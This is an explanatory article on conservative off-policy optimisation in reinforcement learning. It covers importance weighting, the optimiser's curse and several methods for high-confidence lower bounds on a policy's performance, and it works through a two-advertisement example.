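# Conservative off-policy optimisation: choosing a policy by a high-confidence lower bound on its performance

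## Why is it risky to optimise a policy using another policy's data?

Conservative off-policy optimisation is a family of statistical methods for choosing a decision rule using records produced by a different rule. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to act to earn rewards, and it takes much of its statistics from clinical trials and survey sampling. Firms that place advertisements or recommend films, hospitals and online schools all hold large stores of such records. Trying an untested rule on real customers or patients can do harm, and Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, note that accurate simulators of people are hard to build, so the old records are often the only data available. Relying on them is risky because a rule can look excellent in records that contain very little evidence about it.

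Suppose a search engine has room for one advertisement beside its results. The situation is the visitor's query and whatever else the engine knows about the visitor. The action is the advertisement it shows, and the reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its *expected return* is the average total reward it would earn if the engine used it. With one decision per visitor, the expected return is the click rate. Faury, Tanielian and colleagues (2019) remark in *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* that the same vocabulary fits a doctor choosing between drugs, with remission as the reward.

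The *behaviour policy*, or logging policy, is the policy the engine followed when it recorded the data. A *target policy* is a new policy whose expected return we want to estimate or improve using that data.

### One outcome per record

Each record holds a situation, the action, the probability with which the behaviour policy took that action, and the reward. It doesn't include the rewards that other advertisements would have earned. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) calls the recorded result the factual outcome and the missing ones counterfactual outcomes. Much of machine learning doesn't have this gap. For example, a developer can test a new image classifier by counting its mistakes on labelled photographs, because the label is enough to check any answer. But a click on advertisement A doesn't show whether the user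 would have clicked on advertisement B.

The most direct way to fill the gap is to run an experiment that shows B to some visitors. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), who worked on advertising for Microsoft's search engine Bing, list three drawbacks in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*: engineers must fully build the new policy, each experiment typically takes a couple of months, and traffic is limited. Experiments are therefore practical for comparing two final candidates but not for searching through thousands.

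Comparing the average outcomes of the actions is also unsafe. Bottou and colleagues illustrate this with a study of kidney stones, in which open surgery succeeded in 78% of 350 cases and a less invasive procedure in 83% of 350. Yet open surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The less invasive procedure had the higher overall rate because doctors had mostly given it to patients with small stones, whose condition was less serious. A calculation can correct for this kind of bias if the behaviour policy picks its actions at random with known probabilities, because those probabilities are then the only link between situation and action.

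### Reweighting the records

Write μ(a|x) for the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in situation x, and π(a|x) for the target policy's probability. The *importance weight* of a record is the ratio of the second to the first. If the target policy would show an advertisement twice as often as the behaviour policy did in that situation, each record of it counts double. If the target policy would never show it, the record counts for nothing. From n records, the importance-weighted estimate of the target policy's expected return is

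V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ|xᵢ).

Statisticians call an estimate unbiased when it is right on average over repeated samples, and two lines are enough to show that this one is. Let r̄(x,a) be the average reward of action a in situation x. Then

E[w r | x] = Σₐ μ(a|x) · [π(a|x) / μ(a|x)] · r̄(x,a)

= Σₐ π(a|x) · r̄(x,a).

The behaviour policy's probabilities cancel, and what remains is the average reward under π in that situation. Averaging over visitors gives the expected return. No theory of why people click enters anywhere. (In tasks with many decisions in a row, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step, which causes trouble of its own.)

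Bottou and colleagues tested the method at scale on Bing, where an advertisement must reach a minimum score, called a reserve, to win a prominent place. They multiplied the reserves by a random factor on one slice of traffic and recorded 22 million result pages over five weeks. They then estimated how other reserves would have changed the number of prominent advertisements, clicks and revenue. The estimates closely matched the results from a separate slice of traffic with reserves about 18% lower, but they became much more uncertain for reserves outside the range that the random factor had covered.

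The cancellation in the proof works only if μ(a|x) > 0 wherever π(a|x) > 0. This condition is the most basic form of *coverage*, and it means that the behaviour policy must have some chance of taking every action the target policy might take. Jiang and Xie report that engineers often ensure this by having the running system pick an action uniformly at random a small fraction of the time.

When the condition fails, the formula gives no sign of it. An advertisement with zero probability never appears in the records, so it drops out of the sum as if its reward were zero. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that the average error is minus the reward that the target policy would earn from the untried actions. Where rewards are clicks, untried advertisements look worthless, so the search is accidentally cautious and avoids even the good ones. Where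 rewards are losses, untried actions look better than they are, and the search is drawn to them. In an example from the paper, rewards lie between −1 and 0, a good policy earns −0.1 and a bad one earns −0.7. If the bad policy spends 60% of its choices on untried actions that each earn −1, the estimate omits that −0.6 and puts the bad policy at −0.1, level with the good one. A slightly larger share of untried actions puts it ahead. More records from the same logging policy do not help, because that policy never tries the missing actions.

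Rare actions cause a milder form of the same problem. They satisfy the condition and the estimate stays unbiased, but it depends on a few records with very large weights.

### Two advertisements, a thousand visitors

Suppose that there are only two advertisements, A and B, and that the situation makes no difference. The behaviour policy shows A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. After 1,000 visitors the engine has shown A 900 times, with 450 clicks (an average reward of 0.50), and B 100 times, with 60 clicks (an average of 0.60). Real click rates are far lower, but round numbers keep the arithmetic easy. Now take a target policy that shows B with probability q. Each record of A has weight (1 − q)/0.9, each record of B has weight q/0.1, and

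V̂ = (1/1000) · [450 · (1 − q)/0.9 + 60 · q/0.1] = 0.5(1 − q) + 0.6q = 0.5 + 0.1q.

At q = 0.1 the target policy is the same as the behaviour policy, and the formula gives 0.51, the click rate in the records. The estimate increases as q rises from there, so maximising it leads to q = 1, where everybody sees B and the expected click rate is 0.60. Every record of A then has weight 0 and every record of B has weight 10, so the forecast for all future traffic uses only the click data from the 100 visitors who saw B.

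B may well be better. If its true click rate were 0.50, the same as A's recorded average, it would get 60 or more clicks from 100 visitors only about 3% of the time. That is reasonably good evidence for a single comparison fixed in advance, but much weaker evidence if B was chosen as the best of many advertisements. If twenty advertisements each have a true rate of 0.50 and are each shown to 100 visitors, the chance that at least one gets 60 or more clicks is about 44%. The best of the twenty will have a recorded click rate of about 0.59 on average, even though its true rate is 0.50.

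### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. Every estimate in a set can be unbiased, and the highest of them is still too high on average. Each one is a true value plus an error, so a search for the highest estimate selects partly for value and partly for a lucky error. In symbols, for options numbered j,

E[maxⱼ V̂ⱼ] ≥ maxⱼ E[V̂ⱼ] = maxⱼ Vⱼ,

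and the true value of whichever option wins cannot exceed the right-hand side.

The size of the effect depends on how close the options' true values are. With three options of equal true value, and independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 on average. In a correction to that paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the excess at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and at 0.21 when they are two apart. The original paper gave figures of 0.22 and 0.05 for those two cases, which were far too low.

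Some off-policy estimates are noisier than others. The estimate for a policy that resembles the behaviour policy draws on nearly all the records, while the estimate for one that differs greatly draws on a few heavily weighted records. The largest overestimates therefore tend to occur among the policies with the least evidence. If all the estimates were equally noisy and nothing else were known about the policies, the one with the highest estimate would still be the best bet, although the curse would bias its estimate upward. Faury and colleagues argue that with advertising logs, where the possible actions are very numerous and each has few records, ranking by estimated reward can produce a poor choice as well as a poor forecast.

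### Policies that can tell visitors apart

Twenty advertisements make a small search. A policy that may respond to the situation has far more room. Go back to the 1,000 visitors, suppose that the engine can tell every one of them apart, and let the policy treat each differently. The policy with the highest estimate then repeats the recorded advertisement for everyone who clicked and shows the other one to everyone who did not. Its estimate is

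(450/0.9 + 60/0.1) / 1000 = 1.10,

a click rate of 110%. If the true rates are 0.50 for A and 0.60 for B whoever the visitor is, this policy would really earn about 0.55, less than B for everybody. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, describe the general pattern: given enough freedom, the best-scoring solution puts as much probability as possible on the highest reward in the sample.

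Some of the inflation comes from the weights alone. The importance weights for the policy above average 1.10 because the search fitted the policy to the records, whereas the weights for a policy fixed in advance average 1 over repeated samples. The inflation can be larger. Suppose every visitor pays 1 whatever the engine shows, so every policy earns exactly 1. A policy that copies the recorded action for each visitor has a weight of 1/0.9 on 900 records and 10 on the other 100. These weights average 2, so the estimate is also 2.

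Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, called this problem propensity overfitting. According to *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (2020), when all rewards are positive, the search maximises the sum of the weights instead of the value. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) identifies the cause more precisely as moving weight from unlucky visitors to lucky ones, which inflates the estimate. A policy may legitimately move probability between actions for a given visitor, but it cannot influence which visitors arrive.

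### Predictive models and held-out records

One response is to drop the weights and fit a model that predicts the reward of every action, tried or untried. The search then favours actions whose reward the model overestimates. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) constructs a case in which the outcome rises steadily with the level of a treatment until close to the top of the range, then falls to zero. A straight line fits nearly all of the data very well, but its prediction is highest at the maximum level. There it predicts almost the best achievable outcome, while the true outcome is zero.

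They found that 53 of 55 *Management Science* papers reporting gains from a data-driven policy used model-based evaluation. They also simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could beat a random one, and the usual method still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published estimates for the real problem range from 22% to 75%. The simulation does not prove those gains false, and one of the teams behind them has since shown with model-free estimates that its method does improve employment.

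It is better to split the records, using one half to choose the policy and the other to estimate its return. With importance weights, this estimate is unbiased because the second half had no influence on the choice. But Bastani and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that such methods correct only the evaluation. If the search has settled on a poor policy, the held-out half shows this sooner but does not help find a better one.

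Bottou and colleagues recognised early that the search must maximise something other than the plain estimate. They computed confidence intervals for their advertising estimates and judged it "unwise" to maximise the estimate itself, because its peak may lie where the behaviour policy explored little. They instead maximised an estimate of a lower bound, in which records with extreme weights contribute zero, and used this method to tune the settings of Bing's advertisement auctions with data from 12 million result pages. The remedy is to choose the policy with the highest *lower confidence bound*. This is a number computed from the records that lies below the policy's true expected return with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small error probability chosen beforehand.

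## How is a lower bound computed from another policy's data?

If the target policy is fixed before looking at the records, the importance-weighted estimate of its expected return is an average of n numbers, one per record. The simplest lower confidence bounds are that average minus a margin for sampling error. Methods differ in the size of the margin and the assumptions that justify it.

The guarantee of "probability at least 1 − δ" describes the method over repeated use. If the behaviour policy collected many separate data sets and the method computed a bound from each, at most a fraction δ of the bounds would exceed the target policy's true expected return. With δ = 0.05, that is at most one in twenty. The true return is fixed while the bound varies between data sets, and nothing in a single data set shows whether its bound is too high. A method that always returns zero satisfies the guarantee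 whenever rewards cannot be negative. Validity alone is therefore easy to achieve, and the difficulty is in computing a valid bound that is close to the true return.

### Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein inequality

In a task with several decisions, each record is a *trajectory*, the whole sequence of situations, actions and rewards. Let Rᵢ be the total reward in record i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let wᵢ be the record's importance weight. The *weighted return* is Xᵢ = wᵢRᵢ. The weighted returns are independent and never negative, and each has expected value μ, the expected return of the target policy. Their average is X̄, and b is the largest value any of them could take.

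Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that X̄ overshoots μ by t or more:

P(X̄ − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²/b²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin. With probability at least 1 − δ,

μ ≥ X̄ − b √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Quadrupling the number of records halves the margin. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.5% widens the margin by only a third, because the margin depends on δ only through a logarithm. The margin is proportional to b, the largest possible weighted return, so a tenfold increase in b requires a hundred times as many records to keep the margin the same.

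In the example of the two advertisements, the target policy shows B to everybody. Each of the 60 visitors who clicked on B has a weighted return of 10 and everyone else has 0, so X̄ = 0.60 and b = 10. At δ = 0.05 the margin is 0.39, so the lower bound is 0.21. If the engine had shown B to all 1,000 visitors, every weight would have been 1 and the margin would have been 0.039.

Hoeffding's formula uses only the range of the data, so it gives the same margin whether the weighted return is 10 half of the time or hardly ever. The empirical Bernstein inequality, in the form that Maurer and Pontil proved in 2009, also uses the sample variance V = Σ(Xᵢ − X̄)²/(n − 1):

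μ ≥ X̄ − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

Here b is divided by n instead of √n, so its effect shrinks faster as records accumulate. In the advertising example, V is about 5.65. The variance term subtracts 0.20 and the range term subtracts 0.09, which leaves a lower bound of 0.31.

### When the largest possible value is in the billions

With one decision per record, b is at most the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities. Over a sequence of decisions the ratios multiply, so b can become very large. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, give an example from mountain car, a standard test problem. They recorded 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps under a mediocre behaviour policy and used them to evaluate a modified version of that policy. The weighted returns averaged 0.191, and the largest observed was about 316. The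 largest possible value was about 10^9.4, which a ratio of just under 3 at each of the 20 steps is enough to produce.

For a quantity that must lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000 and the empirical Bernstein inequality gave −129,703. (Working backwards from either number gives a largest possible value of about 1.5 billion, somewhat below the 2.5 billion that 10^9.4 stands for. The comparison is the same either way.)

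An inequality due to Anderson, which Massart later sharpened, does not depend on b. For any distribution of weighted returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of records below any given level is within ε = √(ln(2/δ)/2n) of the true share, at all levels at once. In the worst case consistent with this, a fraction ε of the probability that appears to be at the top of the distribution is actually at zero. Anderson's bound is therefore the average after replacing the largest fraction ε of the weighted returns with zero.

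On mountain car, ε was 0.43%, or about 430 of the 100,000 trajectories, and the bound was 0.055. Those 430 trajectories therefore supplied about 70% of the original estimate. The method requires all the records to come from a single behaviour policy. It also does badly when large values are common. In the advertising example, it removes 43 of the 60 clicks and gives a bound of 0.17.

### Capping the weighted returns

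Thomas and colleagues combined the strengths of both approaches. Choose a cap c and replace each Xᵢ with Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c). *Clipping* of this kind can only lower a number, so the expected value of Y is at most μ, and any valid lower bound on it is also a valid lower bound on μ. Since Y lies between 0 and c, the empirical Bernstein inequality applies with c in the place of b:

μ ≥ Ȳ − √(2V_Y ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

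where Ȳ and V_Y are the average and sample variance of the capped values. The largest possible weighted return has dropped out, and nobody needs to know it. The full theorem also allows a different cap for each record, which is useful when the records come from several behaviour policies.

Capping makes the estimate too low on average, which loosens the lower bound but never invalidates it. The same reasoning applies to actions that the behaviour policy never takes. The estimate omits their returns, but Thomas and colleagues prove that the lower bound remains valid because rescaled returns cannot be negative.

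The cap should be low enough to keep the range term small, but high enough to avoid discarding real returns. On the mountain-car data the best cap was around 100, which makes the range term about 0.009. But trying many caps on the same records and keeping the highest bound would bring back the optimiser's curse. Thomas and colleagues therefore use 1/20 of the records to predict which cap will give the highest bound, and compute the bound itself on the other 19/20. They found this split by trial and call the procedure ad hoc.

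The result on mountain car was 0.154, about four-fifths of the estimate. The table lists the 95% bounds for mountain car and the advertising example. In the advertising example, the capped bound assumes a cap of 10 and the same share of clicks in the 950 remaining records.

| Method | Showing B to everybody (estimate 0.60) | Mountain car (estimate 0.191) |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.21 | −5,831,000 |
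| Empirical Bernstein | 0.31 | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.17 | 0.055 |
| Capped, Thomas and colleagues | 0.30 | 0.154 |

Capping the weights does not help in the two-advertisement example, because a tenth of the records have a weight of 10. It helps when the largest possible weight is far larger than any weight in the data, as it usually is in long tasks.

The same paper includes a more realistic test, using a simulator that Adobe built from the web traffic of a Fortune 50 company. A policy chose between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per visitor, using 31 features of the visitor, and earned 1 for each click. Visitors clicked on only about 0.38% of the advertisements shown. The behaviour policy's true expected return was 0.0765 clicks per visitor, and a new policy's was 0.086, about 12% higher.

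After 2 million trajectories from the behaviour policy, the capped bound for the new policy reached 0.077, enough to certify an improvement with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's bound was still below −22 after 20 million. The company's site received several hundred thousand visitors a day, so collecting 2 million trajectories would take a week or two. But the certified gain was tiny compared with the real one, and the researchers concede that it might not justify the cost of switching policies. Another 3 million trajectories raised the bound to 0.0803.

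### Tighter bounds that are only approximately valid

All four methods in the table hold for any distribution with the stated range, so their margins are wide. Stronger assumptions can give a tighter bound. Student's t-test assumes that the average X̄ is normally distributed, which is nearly true when n is large, by the central limit theorem. The bound is X̄ − t·√(V/n), where t is about 1.65 for δ = 0.05 and a large sample. For the policy that shows B to everybody, it is 0.48.

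The bootstrap estimates the distribution of the average weighted return by resampling the data. A computer draws n records at random, with replacement, from the n available and computes their average weighted return. It repeats this perhaps 2,000 times and takes the 5th percentile of the averages as the lower bound. A common version, called BCa, also corrects for bias and skew. The method works well if the sample resembles the population, but a finite sample is not guaranteed to.

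Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, checked how often each kind of bound is wrong. They drew samples of 20 to 2,000 numbers from a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail, with a mean of 100. Over 100,000 trials, they counted how often a 95% lower bound was above 100. The capped bound never was. The t-test's error rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% in large ones, while the bootstrap's was around 5% at all sample sizes. In his doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) repeated the check with a million trials and samples as small as five, and found that the bootstrap's error rate was slightly above 5%.

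The capped bound made no errors, although it was allowed a 5% error rate, and this excess caution is why it needs so much data. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* calls the t-test and the bootstrap "semi-safe" because they would be safe if not for one assumption that is reasonable but false. According to *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), accepting that assumption can cut the data needed by a factor of about ten, and medical researchers rely on the bootstrap for high-risk predictions.

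The gamma check is a fairly easy test, however. The largest of 2,000 draws from that distribution is typically around 500, or five times the mean, whereas the largest weighted return on mountain car was about 1,650 times the average. Heavy upper tails tend to make these lower bounds too cautious, because most samples miss the rare large values and so their averages are too low. But Thomas and colleagues warn that the t-test's error rate can still exceed δ.

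### Self-normalised weights

Some of the noise in a weighted estimate has nothing to do with rewards. Suppose that by chance the engine had shown B to 120 of the 1,000 visitors instead of 100, and 72 had clicked. B's click rate would still be 60%, but the estimate for showing B to everybody would be 10 × 72/1000 = 0.72. *Self-normalised* weighting, also called weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of records:

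V̂_SN = Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

In this case the self-normalised estimate is 720/1200 = 0.60. It always stays within the range of the recorded returns, so it cannot give a click rate of 110%, as the plain weights did earlier. The margin is also smaller. With the original 100 showings of B, a normal approximation for the self-normalised estimate gives a lower bound of about 0.52, compared with 0.48 with plain weights. The new bound is just above the 0.51 that the behaviour policy earned in the records.

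The drawback of weighted importance sampling is that it is biased. With a single record the weight cancels, and the estimate is the recorded return, which on average equals the behaviour policy's expected return. *Bootstrapping with Models* describes how the estimate moves towards the target policy's value as the number of records grows. When the target policy is worse than the behaviour policy, an estimate from few records is therefore too high on average.

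An error in that direction is a problem for a safety check. Thomas lets users combine self-normalised weights with the bootstrap only if they can accept a bound on the performance of the better of the two policies, which may be the old one. He classes such bounds as approximate because the exact inequalities in his dissertation need unbiased estimates. Later researchers derived bounds for self-normalised estimates, but nobody has shown that these bounds tighten at the usual 1/√n rate for every distribution.

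### How tight can a bound be?

Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2025), in *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting*, proved a limit that no method can beat. It depends on the *second-moment divergence* d2, which is the average squared importance weight under the behaviour policy. This equals 1 when the two policies agree and 10 for the policy that shows B to everybody. If d2 is at least 3 and δ is below 1/4, then for any estimator there is some problem on which, with probability at least δ, it misses the true value by at least

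(M/√6) · √(d2 ln(1/δ) / n),

where M is the largest absolute reward and n is at least ln(1/δ).

The proof uses an outcome that the behaviour policy produces so rarely that, with probability 2δ, it is absent from all n records. The target policy produces it more often. The outcome brings a gain in one possible world and an equal loss in another. When it is absent, the records look the same in both worlds, so any estimate must be badly wrong in at least one of them. With d2 = 10, n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and M = 1, the limit is about 0.07.

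Plain importance weights do not achieve this rate. On some problems their error is of order √(d2/(δn)), which has 1/δ in place of ln(1/δ) and is no better than the classical bounds of Chebyshev and Cantelli. Leaving constants aside, this makes the error larger by a factor of 2.6 at δ = 0.05 and 12 at δ = 0.001. Self-normalised weights can do equally badly. Plain weights do achieve the best possible rate for average squared error, so they fall behind only when high confidence is required.

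The remedy that Metelli and colleagues propose is a smooth alternative to a cap. In its simplest form it replaces each weight w with

w / (1 − λ + λw),

where λ lies between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 stays at 1, and no weight can exceed 1/λ. Their formula for the best λ gives about 0.024 in the advertising example, which turns a weight of 10 into 8.2 and a weight of 1,000 into 39. The error is then at most (7/3)·M·√(2·d2·ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ, once n is large enough. This matches the limit except for a constant.

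The theorem describes how the error scales with δ, n and d2, but constants also matter at ordinary sample sizes, so its bound is not necessarily the tightest for a given data set. For showing B to everybody, the transformed estimate is 0.49 and the guaranteed margin is 0.57, so the lower bound is below zero. The much older empirical Bernstein inequality gives 0.31.

A well-chosen cap on the weights reaches the same rate, as does the logarithmic smoothing that other researchers have proposed. The smooth formula works better when a computer searches for a better policy by making small adjustments, because its value always changes with the policy. Once a weight is above a cap, small changes in the policy leave the capped value unchanged, so the search has no direction to follow. The smooth formula also introduces no bias when the two policies are identical.

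The best λ depends on d2, which may be hard to calculate, so the paper also shows how to choose λ from the data. This method requires stronger conditions, and its error bound is twice as large. One simulation used continuous actions, a d2 of about 28 and 1,000 records to estimate a quantity ranging from −100 to 100. The average error was 5.84 with plain weights, 5.14 with self-normalised weights, 4.22 with capped weights and 2.06 with smooth weights whose λ was chosen from the data. On 11 classification data sets recast as decision problems, the smooth weights did about as well as self-normalised ones. The researchers think this is because a finite set of actions keeps the weights from becoming extreme. These experiments measured how accurate the estimates were but did not test how tight the lower bounds were.

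### Bounds that survive repeated looks

Every bound so far assumes a number of records fixed in advance. In practice, people look at the result, find it inconclusive and collect more data. Thomas and colleagues did this in the advertising simulator, computing one bound after 2 million trajectories, another after 5 million, and a third after running the new policy for 1 million more. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%. If someone keeps collecting data and checking the bound indefinitely, a margin that shrinks like 1/√n is certain to fail eventually.

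A *confidence sequence* solves this because, with probability at least 1 − δ, its bounds lie below the true value at all sample sizes simultaneously. The user can then stop at any time and for any reason. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) constructs such sequences for off-policy data by treating the problem as a series of bets.

To test whether the true expected return could be v, start with an imaginary capital of 1. At each record, multiply the capital by

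1 + λ(Xᵢ − v),

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing that record. If the true value is v, the bets are fair and the capital has no tendency to grow. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ. If the true value is higher than v, the bets are favourable and sensible bets make the capital grow. The lower bound is the smallest v whose capital is still below 1/δ.

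In the advertising example with δ = 0.05, the capital must reach 20 to rule out a value. Suppose the bettor chose λ = 0.04 beforehand. After 1,000 visitors, 60 of them with a weighted return of 10, the capital for v = 0.43 is about 23, so 0.43 is too low. For v = 0.44 it is about 15, so 0.44 remains possible. The lower bound is therefore 0.43, compared with 0.31 from the empirical Bernstein inequality, and a bound computed at any earlier stopping point would also have been valid. A worse choice of λ would have given a looser but still valid bound.

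This calculation does not require the largest possible weight, because the capital stays positive as long as weighted returns cannot fall below zero. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain why that helps in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*. Suppose that a trial gives most patients a new drug with probability 1/5 but a small high-risk group with probability 1/1000. Nearly all the weights for the drug are at most 5, but a method based on the maximum must allow for weights up to 1,000. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a recent application to AI interpretability research, does divide by the maximum weight, so that weight must be known.

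Waudby-Smith and colleagues extended the betting method to behaviour policies that change as they learn. They also added an optional model that predicts rewards. A good model tightens the bound in large samples, and the bound stays valid even if the model is bad, because the known action probabilities keep the estimate correct on average. In a simulated comparison that they say was not comprehensive, their intervals for a fixed sample size were clearly narrower than the 2015 capped bounds. In theory, the best confidence sequences allow unlimited monitoring while widening the usual margin only by a factor that grows like √(log log n), where n is the sample size.

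The betting bounds assume that the policy's expected return stays constant. When Waudby-Smith and colleagues made it jump after 1,000 records, the betting interval no longer contained the true average. They offer a different confidence sequence that tracks the policy's average value so far, however that value changes.

*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) applied such sequences to a short list of m policies. Each policy was given an error probability of δ/m and dropped once its upper bound fell below another's lower bound. In simulations where the best policy's lead was 25% larger than the planner had assumed, this method needed about 20% less data than a fixed-size study. With a lead two or three times larger, it needed 60% to 80% less. Molitor also reanalysed an experiment with 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria that compared doing nothing with seven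 ways of discouraging people from sharing misinformation. The method eliminated two of the eight options after about 1,000 people, and it eliminated doing nothing after about 13,000. Three options remained when the data ran out.

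## Why does maximising the bound keep the new policy close to the old one?

If the margin in a lower confidence bound widens as a policy moves away from the behaviour policy, moving further away raises the bound only when estimated performance increases by more than the margin does. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (Metelli et al., 2018) bases the POIS algorithm on this trade-off. Its bound is looser than most of those described so far, but the formula shows exactly how the margin depends on the distance between the two policies.

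### From importance weights to a margin

Let M be the largest absolute value that a return can take. The estimate V̂ is the average of n independent weighted returns wR, so its variance satisfies

Var(V̂) = Var(wR)/n ≤ E[w²R²]/n ≤ M² E[w²]/n = M² d2/n.

The first inequality holds because a variance never exceeds the average of the squares. The second replaces every squared return with the largest possible one, which leaves d2, the average squared weight, as the other factor.

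Cantelli's inequality turns a variance into a probability. For any random quantity with variance σ², the chance that it exceeds its own average by t or more is at most σ²/(σ² + t²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives t = σ√((1 − δ)/δ). The estimate is unbiased, so its average is the true expected return V, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

V ≥ V̂ − M √((1 − δ) d2 / (δn)).

M, δ and n are the same for every candidate, so d2 is the only part of the margin that depends on the target policy. (The guarantee covers one policy chosen before anyone looks at the records, and searching through many policies weakens it.)

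At δ = 0.05, the margin is √19 (about 4.4) standard deviations, compared with 1.65 under a normal approximation. Metelli and colleagues accept the extra width because tighter inequalities have requirements that often fail when actions are continuous, as when a policy chooses the force applied to a robot's joint. Hoeffding's inequality requires a largest possible weight, which may not exist. Methods based on the sample variance must estimate it from the same highly variable weights. Cantelli's inequality requires only that d2 be finite.

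### Effective sample size

Dividing n by d2 gives the *effective sample size*, which is roughly how many records from the target policy would give an equally precise estimate. The margin is M√((1 − δ)/δ) divided by the square root of the effective sample size. For the policy that shows advertisement B to everybody, d2 is 10, so 1,000 records have an effective sample size of 100, which is the number of visitors who saw B.

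When d2 is unknown, statisticians usually estimate the effective sample size from the recorded weights as (Σw)²/Σw². In the advertising example, this also gives 100. The estimate can be far too high if the target policy favours actions so rare that none appear in the records, because the large weights that would lower it are missing.

### Why a small step costs so little

As long as the behaviour policy covers the target policy, the average weight is 1, so d2 equals 1 plus the average of (w − 1)². A small change to the policy moves each weight away from 1 by an amount roughly proportional to the change. Doubling the change therefore roughly quadruples the amount it adds to d2.

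Metelli and colleagues prove the general version. If a policy has parameters θ and the new policy has parameters θ′, then for small steps

d2 ≈ 1 + (θ′ − θ)ᵀ F (θ′ − θ),

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each parameter affects the probabilities. The estimated return, meanwhile, changes in proportion to the step itself. Sufficiently close to the behaviour policy, the gain is always larger than the added margin. Maximising the bound therefore moves the policy at least slightly towards whatever looks better in the records, even when there are few of them and the apparent advantage is noise.

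d2 grows much faster when the steps are long. If the behaviour policy draws a continuous action from a normal distribution, and the target policy shifts the mean by k standard deviations without changing the spread, then d2 = exp(k²). This is 1.01 for a shift of 0.1, 2.7 for a shift of 1, 55 for a shift of 2 and about 8,100 for a shift of 3. A thousand records therefore have an effective sample size of 990 at a shift of 0.1 and less than one at a shift of 3.

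### The two advertisements again

For a target policy that shows B with probability q, the average squared weight is

d2 = (1 − q)²/0.9 + q²/0.1 = 1 + (q − 0.1)²/0.09,

so here the squared growth is exact. With 1,000 records, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the lower bound is

0.5 + 0.1q − 0.138 √d2.

The first two terms are the estimate, which is highest at q = 1. The bound is highest at q ≈ 0.167, where its value is 0.375. Showing B to everybody has a bound of only 0.164, and keeping the behaviour policy has one of 0.372. Maximising the bound thus raises B's share of the traffic from 10% to about 17%, for an estimated gain of less than one click per hundred visitors. (A bound of 0.375 is far below the 0.51 that the behaviour policy earned in the records, so it doesn't certify an improvement.)

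The next table shows the results for other amounts of data when B still gets a tenth of the traffic and the two click rates stay at 0.50 and 0.60.

| Records | Share of B that maximises the bound | Bound at that share | Bound for showing B to everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.075 | −0.778 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.375 | 0.164 |
| 10,000 | 0.38 | 0.478 | 0.462 |
| 19,000 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

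From 19,000 records onwards, the full switch has the highest bound. This doesn't require relaxing any limit on how far the policy may move, because the margin depends on uncertainty about B, which falls as more visitors see B. A fixed cap of 0.17 on q would still apply after a million records.

How far the policy moves also depends on which bound the search maximises. With the same 1,000 records, the t-test bound peaks at a share of about 0.3, while a bound based on a normal approximation for the self-normalised estimate is highest when everybody is shown B. Cantelli's inequality keeps the policy closer to the old one partly because there is little evidence about B and partly because the inequality is loose, but the result doesn't show how much each contributes.

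### When the penalty is infinite

For continuous actions d2 can be infinite, and then the bound is minus infinity whatever the records contain. If both policies draw actions from normal distributions, this happens when the target policy's variance is at least twice the behaviour policy's. The behaviour policy then takes extreme actions so much less often than the target policy that the average squared weight is infinite. (The body of the 2018 paper gives the limit as twice the standard deviation, but the derivation in its appendix gives twice the variance.)

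As a result, the penalty is larger for widening a policy than for narrowing it. If the mean stays the same, halving the standard deviation gives a d2 of only 1.5, whereas multiplying it by 1.4 gives 3.6 and by 1.42 gives infinity. A search can therefore make a policy more predictable with little penalty but can hardly make it more varied. Metelli and colleagues point out that more variety is sometimes desirable, for example when the starting policy explores too little.

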